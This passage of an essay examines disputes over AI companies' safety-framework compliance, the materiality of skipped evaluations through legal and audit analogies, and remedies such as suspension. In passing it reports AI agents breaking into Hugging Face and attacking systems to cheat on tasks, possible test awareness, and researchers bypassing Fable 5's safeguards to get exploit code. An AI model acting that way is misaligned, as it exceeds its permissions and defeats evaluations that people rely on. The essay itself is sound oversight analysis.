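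Several critics denied that the clause was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. Her article is the Midas Project's own account, so it presents the accuser's side.

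But there is good evidence that the ambiguity was real. Before the dispute began, the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that High cybersecurity ability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. A footnote added that the safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that this wasn't clear. The reviewer considered OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety, so had no reason to invent an excuse for it.

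One reading of an ambiguous clause can still be better than another, and two other parts of the framework count against OpenAI's reading. One lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and High ability in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity clause also requires both, it largely repeats this. OpenAI could answer that the clause makes the report required, not just a potential response.

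The framework also lists arguments staff can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and one is that the model can't act autonomously. This suggests that staff who believe a model lacks autonomy should make that argument in a Safeguards Report, where the Safety Advisory Group can assess it, instead of using it as a reason not to write one. OpenAI told Fortune that its proxy tests showed no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It therefore already had some of the evidence such a report would need.

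That evidence was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the company wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks.

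OpenAI treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it might have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the rule.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

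The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, reportedly operating on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The incident tests OpenAI's good faith. If OpenAI sincerely believed that the need for safeguards depended on autonomy, it should have had them in place for large-scale internal use of any High model it had reason to think was autonomous. The incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same in February.

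### How to choose between readings

A rule's ordinary meaning is the natural starting point, because outsiders rely on the published text and can't see what the company intended. On this basis, Anthropic has the stronger case in the dispute over "public", but OpenAI has the weaker case in the dispute over its table.

The purpose of a rule can be a good reason to depart from its literal meaning. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can "significantly help" certain groups to make new chemical or biological weapons. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic acknowledged that under a "very literal reading" this model and many others already did so, simply by making people more productive. It rejected that reading, explained that it meant something like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and wrote that it would probably revise the rule. Its reasoning is persuasive, because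 a threshold that almost any good model crosses can't be used to identify the dangerous ones. Anthropic revised the threshold in version 3.3.

OpenAI's argument from purpose is weaker. A rule requiring safeguards against misalignment in every model with High cybersecurity ability would be reasonable, especially when the company can't reliably measure autonomy, even though the safeguards might be expensive.

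A company's earlier usage shows how staff understood a rule before they had a reason to prefer one answer, but it is often missing when it would help most. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity, and Mythos Preview was the first model with a system card under Anthropic's new policy.

The timing of an interpretation also matters. OpenAI published its reading on the day of the release, which is better than offering it only after someone complained. But publishing it then doesn't show how the Safety Advisory Group understood the clause when it reviewed the model. Dated minutes would be much better evidence. Anthropic published no interpretation of "public deployment", so outsiders have had to infer one.

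If a rule is still unclear after all this, there is a case for reading it against the company, as courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A commenter in the Mythos discussion similarly argued that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it doesn't want to be held to promises it didn't intend. Companies may respond by promising less, but that seems a better reason to blame them less than to accept their reading, since an honest mistake about an unclear rule can still leave a model without a safeguard.

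Looking at several interpretations together also makes bias easier to detect. Suppose a policy has ten unclear terms, and an impartial reader would settle each in the company's favour half the time. The company could defend any one favourable reading, but if the ten questions are independent, the impartial reader would side with it on all ten only about once in a thousand times. If the company settles all ten in its own favour, its interests are probably influencing how it reads the policy.

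### When vagueness is itself a defect

Companies can't remove all judgement from their rules. Nobody knows how to express "significant risk" as a number that would suit every future model. But the critic sensibly proposed that several disinterested people should be able to apply the definition of "public deployment" and confidently reach the same answer. Anthropic could meet that standard by adding a sentence stating whether access for selected partners counts. It could also set a date for deciding whether a rule covers an internal model. When a simple fix like this would settle whether a duty applies, leaving the gap is a defect in the review's design.

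When a rule's wording requires judgement, the company can at least state its conclusion in that wording. The critic suggested that Anthropic follow its finding of "very low, but higher" risk with a sentence stating whether the risk was significantly beyond that of the models in earlier Risk Reports. Readers would then know Anthropic's answer, even if they disagreed with it.

Some cases are clear even when a rule's wording is vague. Gallagher reports that Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. It is hard to see how that increase could be immaterial. Google first said that its existing evaluations applied, then added that it had run further ones and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

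Precise rules don't prevent disputes, but they make disputes easier to follow. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, the company released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Readers could immediately see that xAI needed an exception and judge its reason for one.

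The most serious vagueness concerns how much protection is enough. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this would be the right standard for any dangerous ability, so it tells readers very little. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, arguing that the framework guarantees no mitigation practices. If they are right, an outsider could almost never prove a breach, and a company's record of compliance would be weak evidence that its models are safe.

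Someone also has to decide what an unclear rule means. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is in doubt, but Gallagher points out that no independent body resolves such disputes before a release.

### Repair or retreat?

A company that finds an unclear rule should clarify it, and in October 2024 Anthropic promised to do so "proactively". But a clarification can also quietly remove a duty. One way to check is to apply the old and new wording to the same model and compare what the company would have had to do under each.

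Anthropic's other change in version 3.1 resolved an ambiguity in the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.0, a model crossed that threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic wrote that readers could take this to mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and clarified that it meant the pace. By the company's own estimates, Mythos Preview more than doubled employees' productivity but did not double the pace of progress, so it would probably have crossed the threshold under the productivity reading.

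This still looks like a repair. The original wording referred to progress, so Anthropic chose the more natural reading, and it published the change before announcing the model. But its staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than five weeks by then, and Anthropic described the change as minor in the log without mentioning that it could affect the assessment of an unannounced model. Anthropic could have removed the suspicion by publishing its conclusion under both readings.

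OpenAI's promised clarification would narrow its duty, at least compared with the plain wording of the table. The narrower rule may be reasonable for future models if OpenAI develops a good test of long-range autonomy. But it can't settle whether OpenAI complied in February, because people relying on the framework then had only the old text. To make the change openly, OpenAI would have to say that the new requirement is narrower and explain why the broader one was unnecessary.

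## Does a defect matter if the decision would have been the same?

Anthropic concluded that its four lapses had posed minimal risk. A company defending a flawed review can go further and argue that a proper review would have ended in the same approval. If that is true, the defect may seem harmless, and recording it may seem sufficient.

There is a good case that a defect doesn't matter if the decision would have been the same. A company reviews a model to reach a sound decision about releasing it, and if it has reached one, the review has served its purpose. Repeating the review would take specialists away from testing the next model, which is likely to be more dangerous. Users would wait for a product that was safe all along. And if every slip reopened a decision, staff would have a strong reason not to report slips.

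If an executive read all the evidence but forgot to sign a form, the defect doesn't matter, because the decision would have been the same. Skipping a test is different, since it deprives the company of information. The company might have released the model either way, but a pass would have given it better grounds for thinking the model safe.

### A skipped test in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a new model has a 2% chance of having some dangerous property. A test detects the property in 80% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. Under the company's rules, any alarm stops the release. Staff skip the test, and the company releases the model.

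The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 such models:

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe models | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All models | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 models, 20 (2%) are dangerous. The test catches 16 (80%) of those and misses 4. It also wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the 980 safe models and passes the other 931. In total 935 models pass, and the company would have released those with or without the test, so skipping it leaves the decision unchanged in 93.5% of cases.

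Only 4 of the 935 models that pass are dangerous, which is about 0.43%. A company that skips the test and a company whose model passes it both decide to release, but the first takes a 2% risk and the second takes less than a quarter of that.

The difference grows with the number of launches. If the company releases ten untested models and their risks are independent, the chance that all ten are safe is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one dangerous release is about 18%. If all ten had passed the test, each would have about a 99.57% chance of being safe, and the chance of at least one dangerous release would be about 4%.

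Real models from one company are not independent, since they often share data and training methods. If all ten have the property or none does, a dangerous release is less likely, but when it happens, all ten models are dangerous. Whether or not the models are independent, the company releases an average of 0.2 dangerous models for every ten it develops if it doesn't test them, and 0.04 if it tests all ten and releases only those that pass.

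The defence that the decision would have been the same also gets weaker with repetition. If a company skips a test before each of ten launches, the defence is very probably true of any one launch, with a probability of 0.935. But the probability that it is true of all ten is 0.935^10, or about 51%, again assuming independence. That leaves about an even chance that at least one of the skipped tests would have stopped a launch.

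Most of the alarms are false, as someone defending the company could point out. Of the 65 models that the test would have stopped, 49 were safe, so when the test changes the decision, the change is for the worse about three times out of four. Skipping the test avoids those 49 needless stops but allows 16 dangerous releases. Leaving aside the resources needed to run it, the test is worthwhile if a dangerous release is more than about three times as bad as a needless stop. A fault in the model's tone might not be that bad, but help with a biological weapon would be far worse. A needless stop also doesn't have to last long, because staff can investigate the alarm.

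If the test detected only 10% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, skipping it would leave the decision unchanged in 94.9% of cases, almost the same as before. But a pass would cut the risk only from 2% to 1.9%, so the company would lose almost nothing by skipping it. Skipping the better test is much more serious, even though it is about equally likely to leave the decision unchanged. The chance that the decision would have been the same is therefore a poor measure of how much a defect matters.

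### Judging by the result

Other fields have had to decide what to do when a flawed process may have led to the right result. Their rules don't bind a company reviewing its own model, but each was written to address a similar problem.

When an American federal agency makes a procedural mistake, courts ask whether the mistake was prejudicial, which roughly means that it harmed the person complaining. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to two claims for disability benefits in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009). The Department of Veterans Affairs has to tell claimants what further evidence they need, which of it the department will try to obtain and which they must supply.

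Woodrow Sanders claimed that a bazooka explosion in 1944 had blinded his right eye. The department wrote to tell him what evidence was missing but didn't say who should supply it. The Court held that the omission was harmless because Sanders had pursued his claim for decades and should have known that its weakness was the link to his military service. He also never named any evidence that a better letter would have led him to look for.

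Patricia Simmons began to lose her hearing while working near aircraft. The department did not tell her what she needed to show that her left ear had got worse, and she missed an examination of her right ear because she received no notice of it. The Court thought this examination might have revealed further loss in her left ear. It sent her case back for a lower court to decide whether the department should reconsider.

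A skipped evaluation is much more like Simmons's missed examination than Sanders's incomplete letter. Sanders could have said what evidence he would have looked for, but nobody can work out by reasoning alone what a skipped evaluation would have shown.

The lower court had presumed that every such error was harmful unless the department proved otherwise. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for six of the nine justices, thought this too rigid because it would force judges to reopen cases in which the error had obviously made no difference. He wanted them to look at the facts of each case, including how likely a different result was and how the error affected the perceived fairness of the proceedings. But he accepted that judges may learn from experience that certain errors have a "natural effect" of causing harm.

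That idea also applies well to AI companies. Leaving out elicitation techniques tends to make a model look safer than it is, while running a test three days late usually changes very little. A company could make these generalisations with more confidence if it kept a record of its past defects and what each one had hidden.

Judges in England and Wales used to ask whether the outcome would inevitably have been the same without the defect. The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* made it easier for public bodies to defend their decisions by adding section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981. Under that section, the High Court must refuse a remedy if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the person complaining would not have been substantially different. The court can make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest, but it must certify that such reasons exist. *Making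 a difference?*, by the barristers Green and Rowlands (2026), presented the rule as current law in June 2026.

The official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* give the example of a public body that fails to tell someone about a consultation. If others made the arguments this person would have made, and the body considered them properly, a court might let the decision stand. This seems sensible, because a second consultation would probably produce the same arguments and answer.

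The change from "inevitably" to "highly likely" greatly affects how the skipped test is judged. A 93.5% chance of the same decision is well short of inevitable, but most people would call it highly likely. A judge who applied the English rule to each launch separately could excuse all ten skipped tests.

Judging a defect by whether it changed the result makes more sense in a court than in an AI company. A court usually hears one dispute, between a public body and a person who wants a particular outcome, and must eventually end it. An AI company reviews one model after another using much the same process. The people at risk are mostly members of the public, who care how dangerous the model is, not whether the company would have approved it anyway.

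Asking what the company would have done also favours companies that pay less attention to their own reviews. In the example, any alarm stops the release. If managers instead ignored alarms, the test would never have changed their decision, so they could truthfully claim that skipping it made no difference. Anyone assessing that defence should therefore ask what a conscientious decision-maker would have done with the missing result.

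### Judging by the process

Auditors of American listed companies look at what could have gone wrong. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets their standards, requires many of them to examine a company's controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of its accounts. A control might require a second employee to approve every large payment.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a company's controls can have a material weakness even if its accounts contain no material error. The severity of a fault depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect an error, and on how large that error could be, not on whether one has occurred. If nobody checks payments for a year and every employee happens to be honest, the accounts will be correct, but investors will have less reason to trust them, and there will still be no check to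 stop a thief the following year.

Auditors also have a practical reason to care about controls that have not yet failed. They check fewer figures directly when the controls seem to work. The PCAOB (2012) warned that a poor assessment of the controls therefore makes auditors more likely to miss a material error. AI reviewers depend on earlier work in the same way when they judge an external launch using results from monitoring internal use.

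Under the audit standard, a control can be effective even if staff occasionally deviate from it. Auditors also take account of other controls that would catch the same error, if those are precise enough, and consider how much assurance would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". Because the test is what a prudent person would need to know, a defect can still matter when the actual managers would have ignored the alarm.

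The comparison with accounting has limits. Accountants can often find out later whether the figures were right, but an AI company may never learn whether an untested model had a dangerous property, or may learn only after someone has used it. If anything, this strengthens the case for judging the process, since the company can rely less on discovering its mistakes later. Auditors must also be independent, so a company that asks their question about its own process gets only part of the benefit.

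American drug law is stricter still. Under the U.S. Code's *Adulterated drugs and devices* (2010), a drug is adulterated if it contains a filthy or decomposed substance. It is also adulterated if the manufacturer's methods, facilities or controls do not conform to current good manufacturing practice, even when nothing is wrong with the drug itself. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* makes it illegal to put an adulterated drug into interstate commerce.

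According to the U.S. Code's *Section 351*, good manufacturing practice is meant to assure a drug's safety, identity, strength, quality and purity. A plausible reason for the strict rule is that testing the finished product can't do this alone. Testing a pill usually destroys it, so a manufacturer can test only a sample. If one pill in 1,000 is contaminated and staff test 100 pills, they have about a 90% chance of missing the contamination. Patients who take the other pills depend on the manufacturer having made them properly.

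Evaluations of AI models also cover only a small sample of what users will ask for. A good score therefore means more if the company followed a careful process in training the model and choosing the tests. One successful test after release does not make up for a careless process, just as a few sound pills don't show that the factory was clean.

However, the drug rule depends on broad agreement about good practice. AI companies are still working out what good practice is, and their policies change often. If any departure from Anthropic's policy had made a model unfit for release, the three-day delay would have counted as much as the missing elicitation. The strict rule is better suited to a few steps that a company can define exactly and carry out easily, such as recording the reviewers' decision before the launch.

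The four approaches lead to quite different treatments of the skipped test in the example:

| Field | What matters | How it would treat the skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| US administrative law | Whether the error harmed the person complaining | Uncertain, but a court might want the decision reconsidered, as in Simmons's case |
| English judicial review | Whether a substantially different outcome was highly unlikely | Probably excused, if the company can support its figures with evidence |
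| US auditing | Whether the process could let a serious error through | Probably material, unless another check would have caught the property |
| US drug law | Whether the manufacturer followed good practice | A defect, whatever a later test finds |

The auditors' question is the best one for judging how serious a defect is, because a company's reviews have to protect people from its later models as well as the current one. The result still matters when the company decides what to do about the defect. Lord Justice Lewis made a similar distinction in the Court of Appeal's *Bradbury CA Judgment*, writing that whether a breach makes a decision unlawful is separate from whether the court should refuse a remedy. A company can likewise find that a defect was serious and still leave the model in use while staff fix the review.

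### Who has to prove it?

In the example, everyone knows how risky the model is and how well the test works. In practice, a company that skipped a test does not have the result and may not be able to estimate it well. Outsiders usually know even less. Since neither side can prove much, the outcome may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

In *Shinseki v. Sanders*, the majority required the person challenging the decision to show that the error caused harm, as American courts normally do outside criminal cases. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, reasoned that this person can usually explain the harm at least as well as the other side can. Sanders, for instance, knew his own medical history. But someone who challenges an AI company's review has no access to the original test software or the internal records, and may not even know that staff skipped a test. By Breyer's reasoning,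 the company should have to show that the defect was harmless.

Three justices disagreed with Breyer even about veterans. In his dissent, Justice David Souter argued that the department should have to prove its mistake harmless, partly because this would give it "a strong incentive to comply" with its duties. That incentive would be at least as valuable in an AI company. If outsiders have to prove harm, a company that expects a bad result is better off skipping the test, because a skipped test leaves no evidence against it.

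English judges also expect evidence from the body that made the mistake. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) describes the case of Ms Hippolyte, a St Lucian national who applied to stay in Britain under the Windrush Scheme. The scheme covers certain Commonwealth citizens and their children. The Home Secretary refused because Ms Hippolyte had travelled abroad too often, without considering whether to make an exception. The first judge thought it highly likely that the Home Secretary would have refused anyway.

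The Court of Appeal overturned that finding in 2025 because there was no evidence of what the Home Secretary would have decided, and the judge had wrongly put himself in her place. The government tried to supply a witness statement, but the court refused it because the government could have produced it earlier. The Administrative Court Blog's *First appellate reversal of “no substantial difference” finding* (2025) describes the ruling as apparently the first on appeal to overturn such a finding, and adds that courts are less willing to excuse some kinds of legal error than others.

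The Bradbury case had much better evidence that the decision would have been the same. A planning committee in Wales approved two farm structures near the River Wye before officials had finished assessing their effects on the protected river. The first judge called this an "entirely technical breach". The committee had voted unanimously, and it knew that the public body advising it on the environment supported the plans. An official signed the assessments later the same day, and they were materially identical to earlier versions that the public had already been able to see.

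Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal rejects appeal over planning committee breach* reports that Lord Justice Lewis agreed that the committee would very probably have made the same decision. The ruling still established that officials must finish such assessments beforehand, according to Francis Taylor Building's *Court of Appeal Dismisses Appeal in Bradbury* (2025). By contrast, Francis Taylor Building's *Court of Appeal Quashes in Greenfields v Isle of Wight Council* (2025) reports that the same court cancelled a planning permission after the council had failed to publish an agreement setting out the developer's obligations.

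Part of the first judge's reasoning in Bradbury was that the objector had had seven months to prepare her case, so any new argument would surely have come to light by then. That may be fair when the missing step is a chance to argue, but not when an AI review has left out a test that only the company could have run properly.

An executive's assurance that the model would have passed is weak evidence. The PCAOB ranks four ways of checking a control, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, observing them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. It does not accept staff's answers alone as sufficient. It also says auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. A company claiming that a defect was harmless should expect to meet the higher standard.

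Unlike the Home Secretary, an AI company can often run the missing test late. If the model passes, the risk in the example falls to 0.43%, just as it would have before the launch. Anthropic did something like this when a software bug affected its evaluations, and its earlier determinations held. A company running a late test has to test the version it released and set the pass mark before seeing the score. Otherwise, staff who know the model is already on sale may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

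A late pass does not fully excuse the defect. The public bore the full 2% risk in the meantime, and the people who approved the launch did not know that the model would pass. Some steps are also less useful when staff do them late. An adviser will find it harder to recommend against a model that millions of people already use than against one that has not been released.

A company also should not rely too much on the absence of reported harm. In the same example, if half of the dangerous models would cause visible harm within a year, a year without an incident cuts the risk from 2% to about 1%. That is less reassuring than a pass on launch day, and the evidence comes only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

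The estimate also depends on why the test was skipped. If staff forgot it at random, the 2% estimate still applies. But if managers tend to skip it for models that already look worrying, those models might have a 10% chance of being dangerous. The test would then have stopped one launch in eight, rather than about one in fifteen. A company that can't explain why it skipped a test should not be allowed to rely on the lower figure.

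A company should still be able to meet the burden. Breyer warned against asking an agency to prove that no helpful evidence exists anywhere, and an AI company can't prove that no conceivable test would have found a danger. It should only have to show that the missed step would not have given a prudent decision-maker reason to hesitate. If a signature is missing, an email showing that the executive had read the evidence might be enough.

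### What makes a defect material

Whether a defect is material usually depends most on how much harm the missing step was meant to prevent. A small chance that the model helps someone kill thousands of people can make a defect material, while a much larger chance that it has an irritating tone may not. Staff can judge this without an exact probability, and the PCAOB does not ask auditors for one either.

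How much a defect matters also depends on how much the company would have learned from the step and how close the model was to a threshold. Skipping a test that catches 80% of dangerous models is worse than skipping one that catches 10%. If every other result puts the model far below the threshold, one more test is unlikely to change the decision. Near the threshold, even a modest error can matter, especially if it makes the model look safer than it is.

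Another check may have covered the gap, but only if it could have found the same problem in time. Monitoring after launch can make up for a missing test of a model's tone, because the company can withdraw an update within days. It does much less to make up for a missing test of whether the model helps with biological weapons, because a user keeps any instructions the model gave after the company withdraws it.

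Staff should also judge defects together. Consider two independent checks, again with invented figures, that each miss 20% of dangerous models. Together they miss 4%. If a defect raises one check's miss rate to 50%, together they miss 10%, but if both checks have such a defect, they miss 25%. A company that assessed the two defects separately would greatly underestimate their combined effect. A defect that recurs at every launch deserves the same scrutiny, even if no single instance looks serious.

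Dishonesty can make a defect material even if the model is safe. Auditors treat fraud by senior managers as a sign of a material weakness regardless of the amount, presumably because so much else depends on what those managers say. On that basis, Altman's alleged false report about the three GPT-4 features would be a material defect even if the features were harmless. In such cases, a company could adopt something like the English public-interest exception and let its directors reopen a decision even when the outcome would probably be the same.

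A defect may also be material to one group and harmless to another, as Google's late model card was. A company that calls a defect harmless should therefore say which groups it means.

When the stakes are high and the company can't tell what the missing evidence would have shown, it should treat the defect as material until staff have done the missing work. If that work would take only an afternoon, there is little point in debating at length whether it was necessary.

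## Which remedy fits which defect?

A remedy for a material defect helps only if it repairs what went wrong. Matching the remedy to the size of the mistake, with a rollback for a bad lapse and a note in the file for a small one, doesn't ensure that. If an executive falsely tells the directors that reviewers approved a feature, removing the feature doesn't correct what the directors were told. Similarly, an apology for skipping a test doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

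The main remedies are listed here roughly in order of how much they disturb the release:

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Record and correct | A missing signature, a wrong date, an out-of-date procedure | Missing evidence about the model |
| Disclose | A false or missing report to directors, regulators or the public | Decisions people made before they knew |
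| Re-review while the model stays available | Missing or faulty evidence | Harm during the re-review, or earlier |
| Restrict access or add safeguards | Weak protection, or part of the risk while staff investigate | Misuse that gets past the new protection |
| Delay | Missing evidence or safeguards, before the public has the model | Anything the model does while employees use it |
| Roll back | A harmful update, if the earlier version is safe | What people did with the update, or learned from it |
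| Withdraw for good | A danger that no available safeguard can control | Harm already done, and the users' loss of the model |

The order is approximate. A week's delay to an unreleased model may bother users less than a permanent restriction on one they depend on. Disclosure doesn't burden users, but managers may find it harder than a re-review because it is embarrassing.

Many defects need more than one remedy. For example, when OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it still had to add the test it had been missing. A test run after release can supply missing evidence, but it can't undo the public's exposure before then or correct a false report to a board.

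### Leaving a model in use during the repair

American courts face a similar choice when a federal agency makes a rule by a flawed process. A court can cancel ("vacate") the rule, or send it back to the agency for repair and leave it in force meanwhile. According to *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, this choice became a pressing problem as agencies relied more on general rules and judges stopped overlooking trivial errors. Cancelling a rule over a minor mistake could derail an important programme.

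In *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), a dispute about fees charged by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia set out two considerations for deciding whether to cancel a defective rule. One is how serious the deficiencies are, and therefore "the extent of doubt whether the agency chose correctly". The other is the disruption from "an interim change that may itself be changed". If the agency will probably adopt the same rule again after a proper process, cancelling it forces the people affected to adjust twice.

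In a case about the Seabrook nuclear power plant, a court found the reasons for dismissing an objection about an emergency exercise too terse and asked for a better explanation. It left the plant's licence in force because withdrawing it would have imposed an "immensely disruptive interim status quo", according to the NRC. The thin explanation gave some reason to doubt the decision, but not enough to justify closing the plant while officials wrote a fuller one.

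Leaving a decision in force can also make the defect impossible to challenge. The NRC let a mining project go ahead without an adequate survey of the site's cultural and historical resources, unless the Oglala Sioux Tribe could show irreparable harm. The D.C. Circuit (2018) ruled the decision unlawful. It pointed out that the tribe might be unable to show such harm without the survey, and that once the mining had damaged something and given the tribe its proof, "it will be too late". An AI company would make the same mistake if it kept selling an untested model until somebody proved it dangerous, when the missing test was the best way to find out.

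An AI company can use the *Allied-Signal* test if it also considers how much harm the model could do while staff repair the review, and whether the company can still withdraw the model.

Consider again the model with a 2% chance of a dangerous property, and suppose the skipped test takes a week to run. Suspending the model for that week costs its users 1 unit. Restricting it to vetted customers costs 0.3 units and prevents 90% of any harm. The average total cost of each choice then depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do in a week:

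| Harm in a week if the model is dangerous | Leave it available | Restrict it | Suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.2 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 200 units | 4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2,000 units | 40 | 4.3 | 1 |

In the middle row, leaving the model available causes 4 units of harm on average, which is 2% of 200. Restricting it cuts this to 0.4 but adds 0.3 for inconvenience. The choice with the lowest total is to leave the model available when it could do 10 units of harm, restrict it at 200 and suspend it at 2,000. The staff made the same mistake in all three cases, so the seriousness of their lapse can't determine the remedy by itself.

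Nobody will know the real figures, but rough estimates may be enough. In this example, restriction is the best choice for any weekly harm between about 17 and 350 units. A company that can tell an irritating fault from a lethal one can often choose sensibly.

When a company weighs the losses a remedy would cause, it should mostly count those of customers who rely on the model, since they did not make the mistake. If it counts its own lost sales in full, its most popular product will get the mildest remedy, even though more people are exposed to it.

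### Can the company take the model back?

A company can quickly switch off a model that runs only on computers the company or its partners control. Anthropic had to do this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after launch.

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

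On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government applied export controls that immediately barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it got a reply just before 6:58 pm Pacific time and an error a minute later. *Fable's return and fallout* describes the suspension as the first time a government's intervention had led to the loss of general access to a model.

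The problem was a reported weakness in a safeguard, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's release review was defective. A good review can still miss a way around a safeguard that outsiders find later. Anthropic had said at launch that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such methods.

Anthropic also thought the weakness was minor. It reported that every other model it tested, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The safeguards block some harmless requests so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through, and Anthropic says the Amazon method got past only this safety margin. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its claim about other models, including some from competitors, was specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to check.

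Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. But the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

If Anthropic's account is right, the company could probably have added the classifier while the model stayed available. But Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to review the evidence, and the government did not yet have the results on 12 June, so a temporary restriction was easier to defend then than it would have been by the end of the month.

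The suspension was so broad partly because Anthropic couldn't verify customers, so it couldn't keep the model running for only those the order allowed. In the table's middle row, a company that can't restrict access has to choose between 4 units of expected harm and a suspension that causes users a loss of 1 unit, when a restriction would have limited the total loss to 0.7. Companies should therefore build and test a way to restrict access before launch.

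Withdrawing a model can also create risk. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 cut off the partners using it to defend computer systems. Some American organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating over others. If attackers have comparable tools, every week without the model may leave defenders worse off.

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating ways around a safeguard, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score each method on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone else could discover it. The last two criteria are particularly useful for choosing a remedy because they indicate how long the company has before the weakness becomes a practical danger.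 There may be time to build a fix with the model running if a method takes an expert weeks to exploit, but probably not if it works on the first try and is already circulating online.

A company has far fewer options once it has published a model's weights for download. It can delete the files from its own site, warn users and offer a corrected version. But it can't switch off copies on other people's computers, add a classifier to them or monitor how they're used. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. If withdrawing a downloadable model prevented only a tenth of the harm in the middle row, the average harm would fall from 4 units to 3.6, even if users lost nothing from the withdrawal.

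Delay is the last strong remedy for a downloadable model, so a company should hold back the weights even over a doubt that it could reasonably resolve after launch if the model were hosted. The company could also offer the model as a hosted service for several months first. Hosting would give staff time to find defects while they can still act on them, though it would not show everything people could do after modifying the model.

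### When the review works and the model fails

A company may also delay or restrict a model because its review worked and found a danger. In that case, the model or its safeguards need fixing. Repeating the review would only produce the same finding or a pass by chance.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is an example, at least by the company's own account. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first warned on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level. It planned more testing and security before any release, and slower development until the model had the safeguards OpenAI's framework required. By 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had concluded that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release.

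OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI also relied on classifiers, monitoring and limits on access.

To test whether Astra would act without authorisation, staff gave it very hard tasks and easy opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, went after the forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published at launch, reports 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra in what appears to be a similar test. These results are encouraging, provided that Astra did not recognise that it was being tested.

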